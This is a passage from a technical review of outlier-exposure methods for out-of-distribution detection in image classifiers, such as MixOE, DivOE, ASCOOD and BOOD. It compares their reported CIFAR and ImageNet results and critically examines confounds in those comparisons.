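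$$\|h_{\text{out}}\|^2 = m^2\Big[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1+\frac{1}{K-1}\Big)\Big]$$

With ten classes, an even mixture lies at $0.67m$, and a mixture of 90% and 10% lies at $0.89m$. BootOOD adds a small auxiliary network and losses that train the features of mixtures to stay inside the ID radius. It discards the auxiliary network after training and applies a standard score. The details are hard to follow because the printed algorithm rescales every mixture to length one and assigns its target radius at random, which removes the difference in length that motivates the method.

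On near-OOD data, BootOOD's AUROC was 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for ImageNet-200. On each dataset, it beat the methods in the paper's comparison that use no real outliers by one to two points. Wang, Qin and colleagues also report that it beat outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. But Zhang and colleagues had obtained 88.3% with outlier exposure on the same near-OOD test sets, five points above BootOOD.

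BootOOD's results also depend on using a different score for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 it uses the length of the feature vector, which gives an FPR95 of 31.3%. With MSP the FPR95 would be 62.3%, worse than the 34.5% of a nearest-neighbour method with no special training. On CIFAR-100, feature length gave an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than guessing, even though the method was designed to make OOD features shorter. The paper says the score was chosen using only ID validation images, but ID images alone can't show how well a score detects OOD images.

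*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026) makes outliers by damaging the part of an ID image that identifies its class. The method, ASCOOD, computes how strongly each pixel affects the logit of the image's class. For CIFAR-100, it shuffles the most influential 10% of pixels, about 100 per image. The background stays the same, so the network can't rely on it to tell ID images from outliers.

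Unlike BOOD and GCOS, the study includes a direct comparison with real outliers. Outlier exposure drew its outliers from Tiny ImageNet and trained from scratch. The table gives FPR95. Of the five test sets, iSUN contains scenes unlike the CIFAR classes, and the other four are far-OOD.

| Test set | CIFAR-10, real outliers | CIFAR-10, ASCOOD | CIFAR-100, real outliers | CIFAR-100, ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
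| MNIST | 33.3 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 2.7 | 6.7 | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| iSUN | 38.0 | 0.9 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| Textures | 10.7 | 10.9 | 56.1 | 53.1 |
| Places365 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 66.1 | 54.3 |
| Average | 19.5 | 7.7 | 46.8 | 29.9 |

ASCOOD had the better average on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its lead came entirely from MNIST and iSUN, and real outliers did better on the other three test sets. On CIFAR-100, ASCOOD did better on all five, but iSUN alone accounts for more than half of the 17-point lead. ASCOOD also used SCALE, a score that rescales the network's activations, while outlier exposure normally uses MSP, so part of the difference may come from the choice of score.

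### Comparisons that change only the outliers

A table that ranks complete methods can show which combination of generator, loss and score works best on its test sets, but not whether the winner's outliers were nearer to a boundary or whether that was why it won. Moving from outlier exposure to ASCOOD changes the source and position of the outliers, and probably the score. BOOD and Dream-OOD are a closer match, since they share an encoder, a diffusion model and a type of loss. But only BOOD's row has standard deviations, which suggests that the Dream-OOD figures come from an earlier paper. Liao and colleagues also appear to have tuned BOOD's settings on the test sets they report.

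Tests within a single method are more informative. Lee and colleagues compared their GAN, which generates images near the edge of the ID data, with an ordinary GAN, which imitates the ID data itself, and kept the classifier's loss the same. The ordinary GAN often improved detection, but theirs did better in every case. They also trained their GAN alongside the classifier and the ordinary one beforehand, so only their GAN's images could adapt to the classifier.

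SynOOD's ablation keeps the training the same but replaces the repainted photographs with images that a diffusion model generated from the negative labels, without starting from an ID photograph. FPR95 is the average over the four common test sets.

| Fine-tuning | No pictures | Pictures from labels | Repainted ID photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Image layer only | n/a | 22.6 | 17.3 |
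| Image layer and labels | n/a | 21.9 | 14.3 |

Repainting beat generation from labels by 5.3 points with one kind of fine-tuning and by 7.7 with both. This is good evidence that outliers derived from ID photographs can be more useful than generic synthetic ones, at least on these test sets. It doesn't show how much the energy gradient contributed, because no reported result uses repainting without it. The order of training mattered almost as much as how the outliers were made. Fine-tuning the image layer and the labels together, instead of separately, raised FPR95 from 14.3% to 19.4%.

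ASCOOD's ablations suggest that the choice of outlier sometimes matters very little. On CIFAR-10, the best versions of four ways of making outliers (shuffling random pixels, shuffling influential pixels, adding the gradient and adding Gaussian noise) had FPR95 values between 7.7% and 9.3%, compared with 19.5% for real outliers. Even noise worked well, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found something similar useless. The rest of the method is therefore probably responsible for much of the gain. The choice mattered more on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 was 29.9% for shuffling influential pixels, 34.2% for shuffling random ones and 42.6% for adding noise.

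Among these studies, ASCOOD tests the class boundary most directly, in experiments on car and aircraft models where the OOD images show models held out of training. Two versions differ only in whether they add the gradient of the class's logit to the influential pixels or subtract it. For small changes, subtracting lowers the logit and moves the image towards the class boundary, while adding moves it deeper into its own class.

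| ID data | Change to the image | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Subtract the gradient | 60.2 | 86.3 |
| Cars | Add the gradient | 40.8 | 91.9 |
| Aircraft | Subtract the gradient | 50.2 | 83.6 |
| Aircraft | Add the gradient | 47.9 | 89.8 |

Adding the gradient gave better results on both datasets, although the difference in FPR95 on aircraft was smaller than the variation between runs. On these near-OOD images, outliers that the classifier would assign to a known class with more confidence were more useful than outliers closer to the boundary between two classes.

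## Experiments that move real outliers toward the training data

Researchers can also make near outliers by changing each real photograph in a pool so that it is closer to the ID data. This keeps much of the pool's variety, and researchers can train on the same outliers with and without the change. ATOM alters outliers this way mainly to withstand attacks. The three methods below do it to improve detection of ordinary OOD images.

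### MixOE

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) studied fine-grained classifiers, whose classes are all closely related, such as species of bird. For a bird classifier, the most important unfamiliar inputs are birds of other species. In a plot of a standard network's features, the training outliers surrounded OOD images of cars and aircraft, but they did not cover much of the area where images of held-out bird species lay, some of it inside the ID clusters.

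Their method, MixOE, blends an ID image with an outlier and blends the training targets in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

$y_{\text{in}}$ gives the correct class a probability of 1, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same probability. The share $\lambda$ follows a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every share is equally likely, and larger values of $\alpha$ make even blends more likely. A second version pastes part of one image into the other, and $\lambda$ is then the ID image's share of the area.

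Suppose the classifier for cats, dogs, trucks and ships trains on a blend of 60% cat photograph and 40% fox photograph. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the fox photograph has brightness 160 in the blend. The target is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$ for "cat" and 0.1 for each of the other classes. At $\lambda = 0$, the image is the unaltered fox photograph and the target is 0.25 for every class, as in ordinary outlier exposure.

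Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on four fine-grained datasets and held out some classes from each as OOD data. They fine-tuned the networks for ten epochs with outliers from WebVision, a collection of web photographs, after removing 491,000 images related to the datasets' four subjects. The table shows results for the cut-and-paste version, averaged over three choices of held-out classes, with ID images as the positive class. "Other datasets" means images from the other three subjects.

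| ID data | Outliers | Held-out classes, FPR95 | Held-out classes, AUROC | Other datasets, FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | None | 78.6 | 80.7 | 28.8 | 89.6 |
| Aircraft | Unmoved | 79.9 | 80.6 | 1.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | MixOE | 70.5 | 82.7 | 0.7 | 90.1 |
| Cars | None | 43.9 | 90.3 | 12.6 | 91.8 |
| Cars | Unmoved | 47.5 | 89.9 | 0.1 | 91.6 |
| Cars | MixOE | 31.1 | 92.9 | 0.1 | 92.9 |
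| Butterflies | None | 67.2 | 80.4 | 11.5 | 89.0 |
| Butterflies | Unmoved | 69.0 | 79.9 | 6.6 | 88.1 |
| Butterflies | MixOE | 59.8 | 82.8 | 6.1 | 90.1 |
| Birds | None | 77.6 | 77.1 | 31.3 | 82.1 |
| Birds | Unmoved | 78.6 | 77.0 | 2.0 | 82.4 |
| Birds | MixOE | 73.3 | 79.6 | 8.1 | 83.5 |

Training on unmoved outliers worked very well for detecting images from other datasets but slightly hurt detection of held-out classes. MixOE's blending lowered FPR95 on held-out classes by 5 to 16 points compared with unmoved outliers, even though it used half as many outliers per batch. The resulting detectors are still weak, since they accept about 70% of unfamiliar aircraft and birds. ID accuracy also rose, probably because these datasets have only tens of images per class and the blends serve as extra training examples.

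Some of MixOE's gain comes from blending alone. As a control, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues pasted parts of ID images into each other. This lowered FPR95 on held-out classes by 2 to 9 points, which is 30% to 70% of MixOE's improvement over training without outliers. But it worsened detection of the other datasets, so the outliers were still useful.

MixOE does much worse outside fine-grained tasks. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, which has the same lead author, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 88.7% for MixOE, 94.8% for unmoved outliers and 88.0% for MSP without any outliers. On CIFAR-100, MixOE reached 81.0%, less than a point above MSP and seven points below unmoved outliers, and its ID accuracy was the lowest of the three. This may be because MixOE rarely trains the network on a nearly unaltered outlier. If $\alpha = 1$, only one blend in ten is more than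 90% outlier. The unmoved outliers may also have helped because they share a source with half of the near-OOD test images.

### DivOE

The method in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, called DivOE, needs no ID image to blend with. It adjusts an outlier's pixels over several steps to increase the flattening loss $\ell_{\text{OE}}$:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big[x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell_{\text{OE}}(x^{(t)})\big)\Big]$$

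Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For example, with $\alpha = 0.02$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a gradient that stays positive, a pixel that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.42, then 0.44, then 0.45, and stops there. By default, DivOE takes five steps and moves half of the outliers in each batch.

Raising this loss makes the network more confident, so DivOE pushes outliers towards the ID-OOD boundary, possibly across it, and generally away from the class boundary. It can therefore use outliers whose outputs are already flat.

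The 2023 experiments fine-tuned a pretrained WideResNet for ten epochs. The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers and from the larger ImageNet-21K for the ImageNet classifier. In-distribution images are the positive class.

| ID data | Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmoved | 13.8 | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixOE | 13.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
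| CIFAR-10 | DivOE | 11.7 | 97.8 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmoved | 27.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixOE | 35.3 | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DivOE | 24.8 | 92.9 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet | Unmoved | 61.9 | 81.6 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | MixOE | 70.1 | 78.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet | DivOE | 60.1 | 82.0 | 75.7 |

DivOE's gains of two to three points are consistent but come mostly from one test set. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 54.1% to 34.2% on textures and by three points on Places365, but rose from 4.6% to 13.0% on a cropped version of LSUN. It was already almost zero on the other two sets, iSUN and a resized version of LSUN. Zhang and colleagues leave resized LSUN out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

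The paper also includes a good control for the direction of movement. The table gives FPR95 when DivOE changes the same share of outliers in other ways.

| Change to the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 27.7 |
| Away from the ID data | 13.2 | 27.4 |
| Random noise | 13.2 | 26.2 |
| Towards the ID data | 11.7 | 24.8 |

Moving outliers away from the training data did little, so direction matters. But random noise produced about half of the improvement on CIFAR-100 and a quarter of it on CIFAR-10, so nearness explains only part of the benefit.

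If moving outliers toward the training data makes up for a lack of nearby images, it should help most when the pool has none. The DivOE paper tested this on CIFAR-10 by keeping only the outliers that POEM's boundary score ranked as least informative and then shrinking the pool. The table shows FPR95.

| Outliers left | Unmoved | POEM | DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| 30,000 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 16.8 |
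| 10,000 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 17.5 |
| 5,000 | 31.3 | 27.4 | 21.0 |

DivOE's lead over unmoved outliers grew from 4 to 10 points, while POEM's selection gave no consistent benefit. DivOE's lead nearly disappeared in a second test, which reduced the number of outliers without keeping only the easy ones. With 1,000 outliers, DivOE had an FPR95 of 15.4% on CIFAR-10 and 36.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.7% and 38.4% for unmoved outliers.

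The two tests support the idea that moving outliers closer to the training data compensates for a lack of near outliers, but they also suggest that it is a poor substitute for having them. Assuming both tests used the same training settings, 1,000 unmoved outliers from an ordinary pool worked better than 5,000 easy ones that DivOE had moved.

The extra steps make training slower. On CIFAR-100, one training iteration took 0.57 seconds, compared with 0.22 for ordinary outlier exposure. With only one extra step, an iteration took 0.41 seconds and training still achieved about 70% of the gain.

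### Adversarial Outlier Exposure

In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, proposed a one-step method that lowers an outlier's energy:

$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x)\big)$$

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$. If a three-pixel image has gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0) and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the pixels change by −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The energy falls by roughly $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$, so an energy detector scores the image as more like ID data. The network then trains on the moved image with the usual flattening loss.

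For the outliers in these experiments, Botschen and colleagues used about 10,000 images from a GAN trained on the ID data. They leave real outliers to future work. The method would work the same way on real photographs, but how much it would help there is unknown.

The experiments used WideResNets fine-tuned for ten epochs and tested on eight OOD sets, two of which were pure noise. The table gives results with the energy score and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

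| Outliers | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 47.5 | 81.8 | 75.5 |
| Unmoved | 28.9 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 42.4 | 84.4 | 75.5 |
| Random noise added | 16.3 | 96.6 | 94.5 | 31.2 | 91.1 | 75.0 |
| Moved by gradient | 16.0 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 24.7 | 93.7 | 74.8 |

The method lowered FPR95 by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100 compared with training on unmoved outliers. On CIFAR-10, random noise of a similar size did almost as well, so the direction of movement hardly mattered. On CIFAR-100, noise accounted for 11 of the 18 points and the gradient for the rest. Training on noisy outliers may also help directly on the two test sets that consist of noise. With MSP instead of energy, the gains were smaller, at 4 and 7 points, and both again came mostly from noise.

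### Whether a moved image is still an outlier

DivOE and Adversarial Outlier Exposure limit how far each pixel can move, so the content of the image hardly changes. The DivOE paper shows outliers that remain recognisable even at $\epsilon = 0.15$, three times the default. Botschen and colleagues found that their moved images had low energies but did not resemble ID data. A flat target is therefore still right for a moved image, unless the original was a mislabelled ID image.

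The drawback of this safety is that moving an outlier does not change its content. A photograph of gravel still shows gravel, even if the network now mistakes it for a cat. It is near the ID data only by the network's score, so the pool still lacks foxes and lynxes. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues tested held-out classes from the same source as the ID data, but neither of these two studies did, so they provide little evidence about whether this kind of nearness helps with close relatives of the known classes.

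Moving outliers too far can still make training less effective, even when their content is preserved. The table shows DivOE's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 for different limits on movement and different shares of moved outliers. Training with unmoved outliers gave 27.3% in these runs.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | 10% moved | 50% moved | All moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 24.9 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
| 0.01 | 24.6 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
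| 0.05 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.125 | 24.8 | 24.9 | 49.7 |

Moving every outlier by up to 0.05 made detection far worse than moving none. FPR95 on cropped LSUN rose from 4.8% to 61.0%. The paper attributes this to the pool losing its original variety. The network may instead have learned to reject the pixel pattern left by the optimisation and relied less on what the image shows. Unaltered outliers in the same batch would prevent this shortcut. Moving a tenth of the outliers gave the best result at every limit.

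According to the paper, moving the outliers may fail if they start too far from the ID data, and a very large $\epsilon$ can destroy an image's content without making the image more informative.

Botschen and colleagues moved every outlier, using a nominal $\epsilon$ ten times DivOE's default, and still got better detection than with unmoved outliers. As $\epsilon$ grew, detection improved, levelled off and then got slightly worse, while ID accuracy fell by at most 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100. But a stronger, multi-step version consistently did worse than the single step, whereas with DivOE five steps beat one. The two studies used different outliers and losses and moved different shares of the outliers, so they don't show which of these differences explains the conflict.

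MixOE does not limit how far an outlier can move toward the training data, and a blend with $\lambda = 0.95$ is plainly an ID image. It adjusts the target according to the mixing share, so the network is never trained to treat a nearly complete cat as an outlier. But the target depends on nothing else. In the cut-and-paste version, an outlier patch that covers the cat's face lowers the target exactly as much as a patch of the same size that covers the wall behind it.

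Hard targets can do damage when outliers share features with the ID training images. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues added ordinary outlier exposure to training on blends of two ID images. An even blend of a cat and a dog has a target of half "cat" and half "dog", while an outlier with similar features has a target spread evenly across all classes. These conflicting targets cut ID accuracy by up to 10 points and made detection worse than training without outliers.

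In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) argue that MixOE's blends can be ambiguous enough to blur the ID-OOD boundary. When they raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10, which makes near-equal blends more common, a bird classifier's accuracy rose from 81.1% to 84.9% and its AUROC fell from 99.2% to 98.8%. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues had an AUROC of about 80% on held-out birds, so the newer test must have been much easier, and the trade-off may differ on harder OOD images.

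## Experiments that vary how close the outliers are

A comparison between two finished methods covers only two outlier distances. If detection improves as outliers approach the ID data but gets worse once they are too close, then closer outliers could appear to help, hurt or make no difference, depending on which two distances are compared.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the ID data are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The threshold is midway between the edge of the data and the outlier, or at the outlier itself if the outlier lies inside the data. Suppose the OOD test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3.

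| Outlier at | Threshold | OOD accepted | ID rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

Comparing only outliers at distances of 3.0 and 0.5 would suggest that nearer outliers are better. Comparing 1.2 with 0.5 would suggest the opposite, and comparing 2.0 with 0.5 would show no difference. Experiments need to test a series of distances to show that the best outliers are near the data but outside it.

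Some researchers keep the method the same, vary how close the outliers are to the decision boundary, and look for the point where moving them closer starts to make the detector worse. This avoids the differences in network, loss and score that usually separate two published methods. It doesn't isolate closeness completely, because outliers at different distances usually also differ in variety and content.

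### Ranking a pool by hardness

Chen and colleagues' comparison of five bands of candidates was a coarse version of this experiment. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2023) ran a finer one on CIFAR-10 in *Three Factors to Improve Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sorted the images in the 300K Random Images pool by a trained classifier's MSP, from lowest to highest. They then fine-tuned the classifier with ordinary outlier exposure on 30,000 images from one part of the list, and repeated this for other parts. An earlier test had shown that 30,000 images, a tenth of the pool, were enough for good detection.

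The original classifier ranks the outliers once, before training, whereas NTOM ranks its candidates again every epoch. This experiment therefore varies how hard the outliers are before fine-tuning, though their hardness may change later.

Detection generally improved as the outliers got harder, but classification accuracy fell. With the hardest outliers, both dropped sharply. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the size of the drop is difficult to compare with other studies.

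To explain the drop, Choi and colleagues looked at images from the two ends of the list. Many images in the hardest tenth resembled CIFAR-10 images, which suggests the same problem as the near-duplicates in Chen and colleagues' pool. Choi and colleagues didn't test this by removing the lookalikes and retraining.

Semi-hard outlier sampling addresses this problem by training on hard outliers but usually excluding the hardest. It skips the first fraction $q$ of the sorted list and takes the next 30,000 images. With 300,000 images and $q = 0.85$, it takes images 255,001 to 285,000 and leaves out the hardest 15,000. A second version takes every other image to spread the selection over a wider band.

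The table compares this with a new random draw of 30,000 images in each run. The results are averages over eight runs and six OOD test sets, two of them near-OOD. In the long-tailed datasets, some classes have few training images.

| ID data | AUROC, random | AUROC, semi-hard | FPR95, random | FPR95, semi-hard | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, semi-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.45 | 95.64 | 18.70 | 18.04 | 93.07 | 92.90 |
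| CIFAR-100 | 82.14 | 82.90 | 52.88 | 49.98 | 73.81 | 73.62 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 85.13 | 86.43 | 51.46 | 47.29 | 69.95 | 71.35 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 68.48 | 69.70 | 76.82 | 74.51 | 38.83 | 37.77 |

Choosing outliers by hardness gave consistent but modest gains. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC by at most about a quarter of a percentage point over a second baseline, which always used the first 30,000 images in the pool and scored 95.41%. The complete method reached 96.70%, but most of that improvement came from its other two parts, one of which uses distillation to recover accuracy.

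Even these gains are probably a best case, because Choi and colleagues tried 36 combinations of $q$ and spacing and kept the one with the best OOD detection. They don't mention a separate validation set for this choice, and a user who doesn't know what OOD data to expect couldn't choose the same way.

Some of the benefit may also come from the larger gradients that hard outliers produce under the flattening loss. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ has a similar effect without changing the outliers. When Choi and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 5 on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 81.96% to 82.88%, almost exactly what semi-hard sampling achieved, but accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with about 0.2 for semi-hard sampling. On CIFAR-10, the higher weight gave slightly better detection than semi-hard sampling and again reduced accuracy more. In these results, semi-hard sampling gives about the same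 detection as a higher weight with a smaller loss of accuracy.

The best range of outlier difficulty also varied. The settings listed for the complete method skip the hardest 5% of the pool for ordinary CIFAR classifiers, but not for long-tailed ones. For long-tailed CIFAR-100, they use the hardest 10%. This may be because that classifier is right on only about 40% of test images, so its confidence is a poor guide to which outliers resemble ID images. Its hardest 10% may therefore contain fewer lookalikes.

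Choi and colleagues used no hardness sampling with the energy loss on CIFAR-100. They report that sampling sometimes made the energy-based methods worse on the six usual test sets, although it improved results on a benchmark of eleven. An outlier with a high maximum softmax probability (MSP) isn't necessarily hard under the energy loss, so ranking by MSP may select outliers of the wrong difficulty. The different results on the two benchmarks also show that the best range of hardness depends on which OOD images the detector will be used on.

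### Pushing features past the class boundary

BOOD offers a second way to vary how close the outliers are. It picks ID features near the class boundary, pushes them across it and decodes them into images. The full method reached an FPR95 of 10.7% on CIFAR-100, and Liao and colleagues also tested it without each of the first two steps.

| Features decoded into outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
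| Near the boundary, not pushed | 99.61 | 7.83 |
| Random, pushed across | 44.26 | 89.79 |
| Near the boundary, pushed across | 10.67 | 97.42 |

An AUROC of 7.83% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the network separated the two groups well but ranked them in the wrong order.

Liao and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The most likely cause is that a cat feature that hasn't been pushed is still a cat feature, so the diffusion model probably turns it into a picture of a cat. The outlier loss then trains the network to reject pictures of its own classes, with few examples of anything else to reject. New cat photographs resemble those supposed outliers, while house numbers and textures don't. The loss also rewards the network for accepting real training photographs, but the network can do that partly by memorising them, which doesn't help with new ones.

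Another possible cause is that the small function $\phi$ in BOOD's loss, which can learn to treat either high or low energy as the sign of an ID image, learned the wrong direction. If the detector then used the energy itself as its score, the ranking would be reversed. Either way, the damage was mostly limited to detection. Classification accuracy was 76.5%, about a point below the full method.

The outliers in the random-features row also end up just across a class boundary, but their FPR95 was 34 points higher. The main difference is that they usually start deeper inside a class and need more steps to cross, so they end up farther from the real features they came from. This suggests that staying near the ID data mattered more than finishing near a class boundary.

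Liao and colleagues also varied the number of extra steps after the crossing, from zero to five, and found that two worked best. They suggest that fewer steps may leave a feature too close to the ID data. Taking more steps risks carrying it into another class.

Each of these steps may be large. The features have 768 coordinates, and the encoder's training loss rescales each feature to length one. If BOOD takes its steps from the rescaled features, changing every coordinate by 0.015 moves a feature by $0.015 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.42$. Two extra steps in the same direction would then move it 0.83, almost its own length. BOOD's "boundary" outliers may therefore be some way from the boundary, and the experiment can't show what happens at much smaller distances.

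The share of features to keep trades off closeness to the boundary against variety. Of the four shares tested (2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%), a moderate one worked best, and BOOD uses 5%. This keeps 2,500 features from the 50,000 training images, so each must supply 40 of the 100,000 outliers. Keeping 2.5% would leave half as many features, though closer to the boundary, while 20% would give 10,000, including many closer to the centre of their class.

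A further test changed the direction of the push.

| Change to the features | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the class centre | 40.5 | 91.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.0 | 95.0 |
| Towards and across the class boundary | 10.7 | 97.4 |

Noise isn't directed at any boundary, but its FPR95 was far below the 40.3% of Dream-OOD, the best earlier method in the paper, and it achieved roughly 70% of BOOD's improvement over Dream-OOD. In the experiments on moved photographs, random pixel noise also often gave a large part of the benefit. Moving features away from the class centre worked worst. This seems to be evidence against GCOS's choice of the outer side of each class, though the test may have moved the features too far or not far enough, whereas GCOS uses held-out ID images to set the distance.

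### Outliers from three sources

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared outlier sources at different distances from CIFAR-100. They trained classifiers with house numbers, CIFAR-10 images or generated near outliers, then tested the classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, which they had not used for training.

The near outliers come from a GAN whose generator has two extra goals. Its images should look like ID images, as judged by a pretrained network's features, and an ensemble of six classifiers should disagree about them. The measure of disagreement is the mutual information

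$$\text{MI}(x) = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p_t(x)\big]$$

where $p_t(x)$ holds the class probabilities from classifier $t$, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose there are two classifiers, and both give a blurred photograph a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. The average is as uncertain as each classifier, so the mutual information is $0.69 - 0.69 = 0$. If one classifier is certain that a strange image is a cat and the other is certain that it is a dog, the average is still 50-50, but each classifier's own entropy is zero. The mutual information is then 0.69. The measure can therefore tell an ambiguous ID image on the class boundary from an unfamiliar one, which MSP can't do.

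After generating the images, Mukhoti and colleagues kept only those with a mutual information between 0.4 and 0.8, to try to get outliers at an intermediate distance from the ID data. A lower value suggests that the image may belong to a known class, and a higher one that it is too unlike the ID data. The ImageNet versions look like patches of familiar objects in the wrong order, and no longer show anything recognisable.

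The table gives AUROC for two kinds of network.

| Training outliers | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | House numbers, ResNet-50 | House numbers, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 82.8 | n/a | n/a |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| Generated near outliers | 84.4 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 |

On Tiny ImageNet, near outliers gave the best results with both networks, followed by CIFAR-10, house numbers and no outliers. Near outliers beat CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points with one network and 2.7 with the other. The order of CIFAR-10 and house numbers is less certain, because CIFAR-10 led by only 0.2 points with the Wide ResNet. The table doesn't include variation between runs. The ResNet-50 result without outliers (79.52%) is also identical to that network's classification accuracy, so it may be a copying error.

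Compared with training on no outliers, training on near outliers raised AUROC by about 6 points on house numbers, 4 to 5 on Tiny ImageNet, and 3 to 4 on CIFAR-10, so the gain wasn't largest on near-OOD images. Scrambled patches have familiar colours and textures, so to reject them the network may have to learn how the parts of an object fit together. That could help with any image that lacks a known object, near or far.

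The three sources are also unevenly spaced in closeness. Before outlier training, ResNet-50 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 81.0%, CIFAR-10 images with 79.0%, and the generated outliers with only 56.4%. Since house numbers and CIFAR-10 images were almost equally hard to detect, CIFAR-10's advantage over house numbers on Tiny ImageNet is more likely to come from what its images show than from how hard they are to detect.

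The outliers' variety also changes along with their hardness. The house-number images cover ten digits and CIFAR-10 covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle, while a GAN trained on CIFAR-100 can draw on features of a hundred classes. Two controls would have helped separate these effects: outliers from an ordinary GAN trained on the same images, and generated outliers that failed the mutual-information filter. Mukhoti and colleagues report neither control, and they don't compare their near outliers with a broad pool of real photographs.

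### Changing variety instead of closeness

The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that CIFAR-10 outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Much of the difference may come from what counts as a useful gain. In the newer study, CIFAR-10 outliers raised AUROC by 1 to 4 points on the two test sets in the table. In the older one, a broad pool of web images raised average AUROC by 15 points, so a gain of 2 points would look negligible by comparison.

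The training and tests also differed. Hendrycks and colleagues usually fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs, while Mukhoti and colleagues appear to have used outliers throughout a normal 350-epoch training run. The newer study's main test set is Tiny ImageNet, which shows many animals and vehicles, as CIFAR-10 does. The older study's average includes results on artificial noise and textures, which a network learns less about from CIFAR-10 photographs.

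Hendrycks and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, using outliers from an increasing number of CIFAR-100 classes for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Because all the outliers came from one dataset, their variety changed much more than their closeness. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. With one OOD image for every five ID images, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 17%.

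| Outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5 |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5 |

The first and last rows come from the paper's main comparison, so their training details may differ slightly from the other rows. Going from 10 to 30 classes raised AUPR by 6.6 points, and adding another 20 raised it by only 0.2. Adding classes also added images unless the total was fixed, but Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gain to variety. The broad pool did better still, although most of its images are probably less similar to CIFAR-10 than the CIFAR-100 images are.

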